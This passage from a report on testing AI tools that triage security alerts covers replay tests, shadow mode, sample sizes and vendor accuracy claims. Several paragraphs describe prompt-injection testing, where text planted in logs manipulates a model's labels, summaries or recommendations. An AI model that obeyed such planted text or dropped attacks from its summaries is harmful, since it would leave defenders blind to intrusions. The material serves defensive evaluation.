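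According to *DiagChain* (2026), the results of interactive tests depend on the length of the investigation, how much data the agent has to search, how the software presents the evidence, and the limit on steps or cost. A product with a tighter limit than the benchmark may stop before it reaches the evidence.

A poor multiple-choice score may justify rejecting a model, but a high score is not enough to justify accepting one. Deason and colleagues warn against using their benchmark scores to predict performance in live use. They consider the benchmark useful for comparing models and expect organisations to build tests from their own data.

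### Replaying past incidents

A replay tests the tool on recorded logs from incidents whose outcome the SOC knows. The team loads the logs into a copy of its SIEM, starts the tool with one alert at a time and compares its verdicts with the known answers. Tsegai and colleagues showed that this is practical with public recordings. Deason and colleagues advise building internal test sets, which supports replaying an organisation's own incidents.

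A fair test gives the tool only the information that was available when the alert appeared. A case note written two days later or a threat report published after the attack could give away the answer. Accounts of well-known incidents may also be in the model's training data. Jajodia and colleagues took their incidents from public training sites with published solutions, so they reworded the descriptions, removed company names and renamed the files. They also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training ended, which is stronger protection than rewording.

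A replay can include only the attacks that somebody noticed. If the SOC's current methods miss a kind of intrusion, a tool that also misses it can still score perfectly. Alerts labeled harmless need equally careful checking, since one that analysts closed in thirty seconds may have been a missed attack.

The team should also set its thresholds before seeing the test results. Canale chose thresholds on three simulated periods, aiming for at most ten false alarms a day, and applied them to seven others. His better designs averaged between 8.7 and 11 false alarms a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven periods. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards to suit each period would have made the limit look easy to meet.

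### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool assesses live alerts, but its verdicts have no effect. Analysts work as usual, preferably without seeing the verdicts, and someone later reviews the cases where the tool's verdicts differ from the analysts'. This tests the exact product on the organisation's current data and under conditions that tidy recorded data may not reflect, such as missing logs, slow searches and service failures.

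Disagreements between the analyst and the tool are easy to find, but they don't reveal attacks that both dismissed. A SOC that leaves most of its alerts uninvestigated also has nothing to compare with most of the tool's verdicts. To get a fair estimate of the tool's accuracy, it would need to investigate a random sample of alerts more thoroughly than usual.

Shadow mode is also slow. If a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and 1 in 1,000 comes from an attack, it sees about three attack alerts a day. Collecting 300 would take 100 days even if analysts recognised every one, and several might come from the same attack. Shadow mode closely resembles actual use, which is a good reason to use it, but no published experiment appears to have measured how well its results predict a triage tool's later missed-attack rate.

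### Unfamiliar attacks, hostile text and changed models

Canale recommends keeping some attack types out of all training and tuning, then testing on them. His final design's detection rate fell sharply on held-out types, which strongly supports this advice. A buyer can do something similar by simulating a few attacks without telling the vendor which ones. Canale also recommends that organisations training their own model test the results of several training runs, because one run may be unusually good or bad.

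NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile calls for hostile inputs in tests before deployment. Pandey and Bhujang say these tests should go beyond blunt commands to the model, which their model rejected most easily. Canale recommends letting the attacker see the verdict and try again, up to a fixed number of times. In his test of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, repeated attempts succeeded far more often than single ones. Tests should also include plausible false evidence and check whether summaries omit attacks.

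Repeated runs show whether the tool gives the same verdict each time, which Gemini 4 did not always do in Canale's tests. Running 30 attacks ten times each produces 300 verdicts but shows only how the tool handles those 30 attacks.

Every change of model requires a new test, even when the new model is better in general. On a scale of 1 to 10, Elastic gave GPT-5.5 an 8 for alert analysis and the newer GPT-6 Astra a 4. Elastic does not recommend models for tasks on which they score 5 or below. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 7.25 overall, compared with 9.24 for Claude Opus 5. It did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 on the main suite, but its score for sorting alerts into attacks was 6.3, down from 9.5.

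Each alert-analysis score comes from only three requests, so a couple of bad answers could explain a large drop. Some scores may also reflect refusals or technical failures. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 9 for alert analysis but zero for sorting alerts. The change still matters, because a tool that refuses a task or crashes during it leaves the SOC without an answer.

When several parts of a product change together, the team should try to test them separately. *CortexCTI* (2026) is a good model. It compared two ways of giving an agent the same threat intelligence while keeping the language model, data, temperature and 20-step limit the same. A difference in the results could then be traced to the new tools and instructions.

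### Simulated models and simulated companies

Testing a real model costs money and its answers may vary, so researchers sometimes use a scripted substitute. Pandey and Bhujang wrote one to imitate a model reading logs that contain planted text. They based its behaviour on earlier research into prompt injection, then compared its predictions with GPT-4o mini's results in the same 48 conditions.

The correlation between the script's predicted attack success rates and the actual rates was 0.22 for labelling log entries, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. On average, the predictions were wrong by 22 to 30 percentage points. When the attacks were blunt commands and no defence was in place, the script predicted that 92% of attacks on the labelling task would succeed,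 but none did.

Some of the script's predictions were accurate. It predicted a 95% success rate for the most successful attack on undefended summaries, and the real figure was 96%. But nobody could have known in advance which predictions to trust. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that a simulated model can suggest hypotheses but cannot provide evidence that a real model resists manipulation.

Simulated companies pose a similar problem. Canale also ran his conventional detection software on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The records contain 169 cases of activity by a red team, a group that attacks an organisation to test its defences. Even when he allowed 100 false alarms a day, only one alert caught any of that activity.

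The comparison is harsh because his software combines evidence from many sources. The laboratory's records came from only one source, compared with 35 in his simulated company. Many real companies probably fall between the two, and a vendor's demonstration is likely to resemble the simulation more than the laboratory.

### How many attacks a test needs

In the first three simulated periods, Canale's final design missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict. At 95% confidence, this result rules out only missed-attack rates above about 11%, because a design with an 11% rate would still catch all 25 attacks about one time in twenty.

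On three fresh periods, the model missed four of 23 attacks, or 17%. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 39%. Across both tests, it missed four of 48 attacks, or about 8%, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%.

Chance may explain the difference between the two tests. If the true rate were the same in both, all four misses would fall among the later 23 attacks about 5% of the time. The later result still deserves more weight, because Canale had fixed the design before generating those periods. A designer who sees the results while choosing between versions tends to choose one that suits the test. Two of the four missed attacks were also of held-out types. Canale attributes the perfect result to the first three periods rather than to the design.

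For a test with *n* independent attacks and no misses, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Each miss makes the necessary test larger:

| Missed-attack rate to rule out | Attacks needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

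Showing that a tool misses fewer than 1% of attacks takes about 300 test attacks without a miss. Even a good tool could easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of attacks would get through 299 without a miss only 22% of the time. To give such a tool a fair chance, a buyer needs a larger test that allows a few misses.

The public alert benchmarks are too small for this purpose. A perfect score on SIABench's 55 attack alerts would rule out only miss rates above about 5%. ALERT-BENCH has 225, which would lower that limit to 1.3% if the alerts were independent, but nearly all of them record web-server scanning in a single attack. Recognising many alerts from one scan is very weak evidence that a tool can recognise a stolen password.

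Testers should therefore count separate attacks, spread across the kinds the organisation expects. If 300 attacks include 280 scans and 20 thefts of cloud passwords, a tool that catches them all could still have a true missed-attack rate as high as about 14% for the thefts. Few organisations can collect hundreds of confirmed attacks of each kind. A vendor could combine cases from many customers, as long as it reports results separately for different sorts of network.

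### Vendors' accuracy claims

A vendor could truthfully claim that its tool agrees with human analysts on 99.9% of alerts even if the tool detected no attacks. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 alerts come from attacks, and that the analysts recognised 60 of these and dismissed every other alert. A tool that dismissed all 100,000 would agree with the analysts on 99.94% of them, including the 40 attack alerts that the analysts missed.

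A claim about missed attacks is more useful, but readers also need to know how many attacks were tested. A claim of "fewer than 1% missed" could be based on a test of 40 attacks with no misses, but a tool that misses about 7% of attacks could also produce that result. Two misses in 700 independent attacks would support the claim.

Benchmarks that vendors publish about other companies' models need a different kind of caution. *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reports that no general model passed the threat-hunting test from the vendor Simbian. The pass mark is meant to be the minimum for working without supervision, so the result is a reasonable argument against using those models unsupervised, but it isn't evidence that Simbian's own product would pass.

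Before letting a tool close alerts, a buyer would need to see:

- the number of separate attacks tested and missed, and the number of harmless alerts escalated, for each kind of alert the tool will judge
- the exact model version, instructions, tools and thresholds, with the date of the test
- which attacks the vendor used for tuning, and the results on those it did not use
- the results with planted commands and with plausible false evidence, including the number of attempts allowed
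- how the testers established the right answers, and whether they could see the tool's verdicts
- how a simple set of fixed rules performed on the same alerts

The buyer then needs to check the vendor's figures on its own network. Replaying 50 known attacks cannot show that a tool misses fewer than 1% of attacks, but it can quickly expose a bad tool. A tool that misses 10% of attacks would miss at least one of the 50 about 99.5% of the time. Catching all 50 would justify a longer trial in shadow mode, but not letting the tool close alerts without review.
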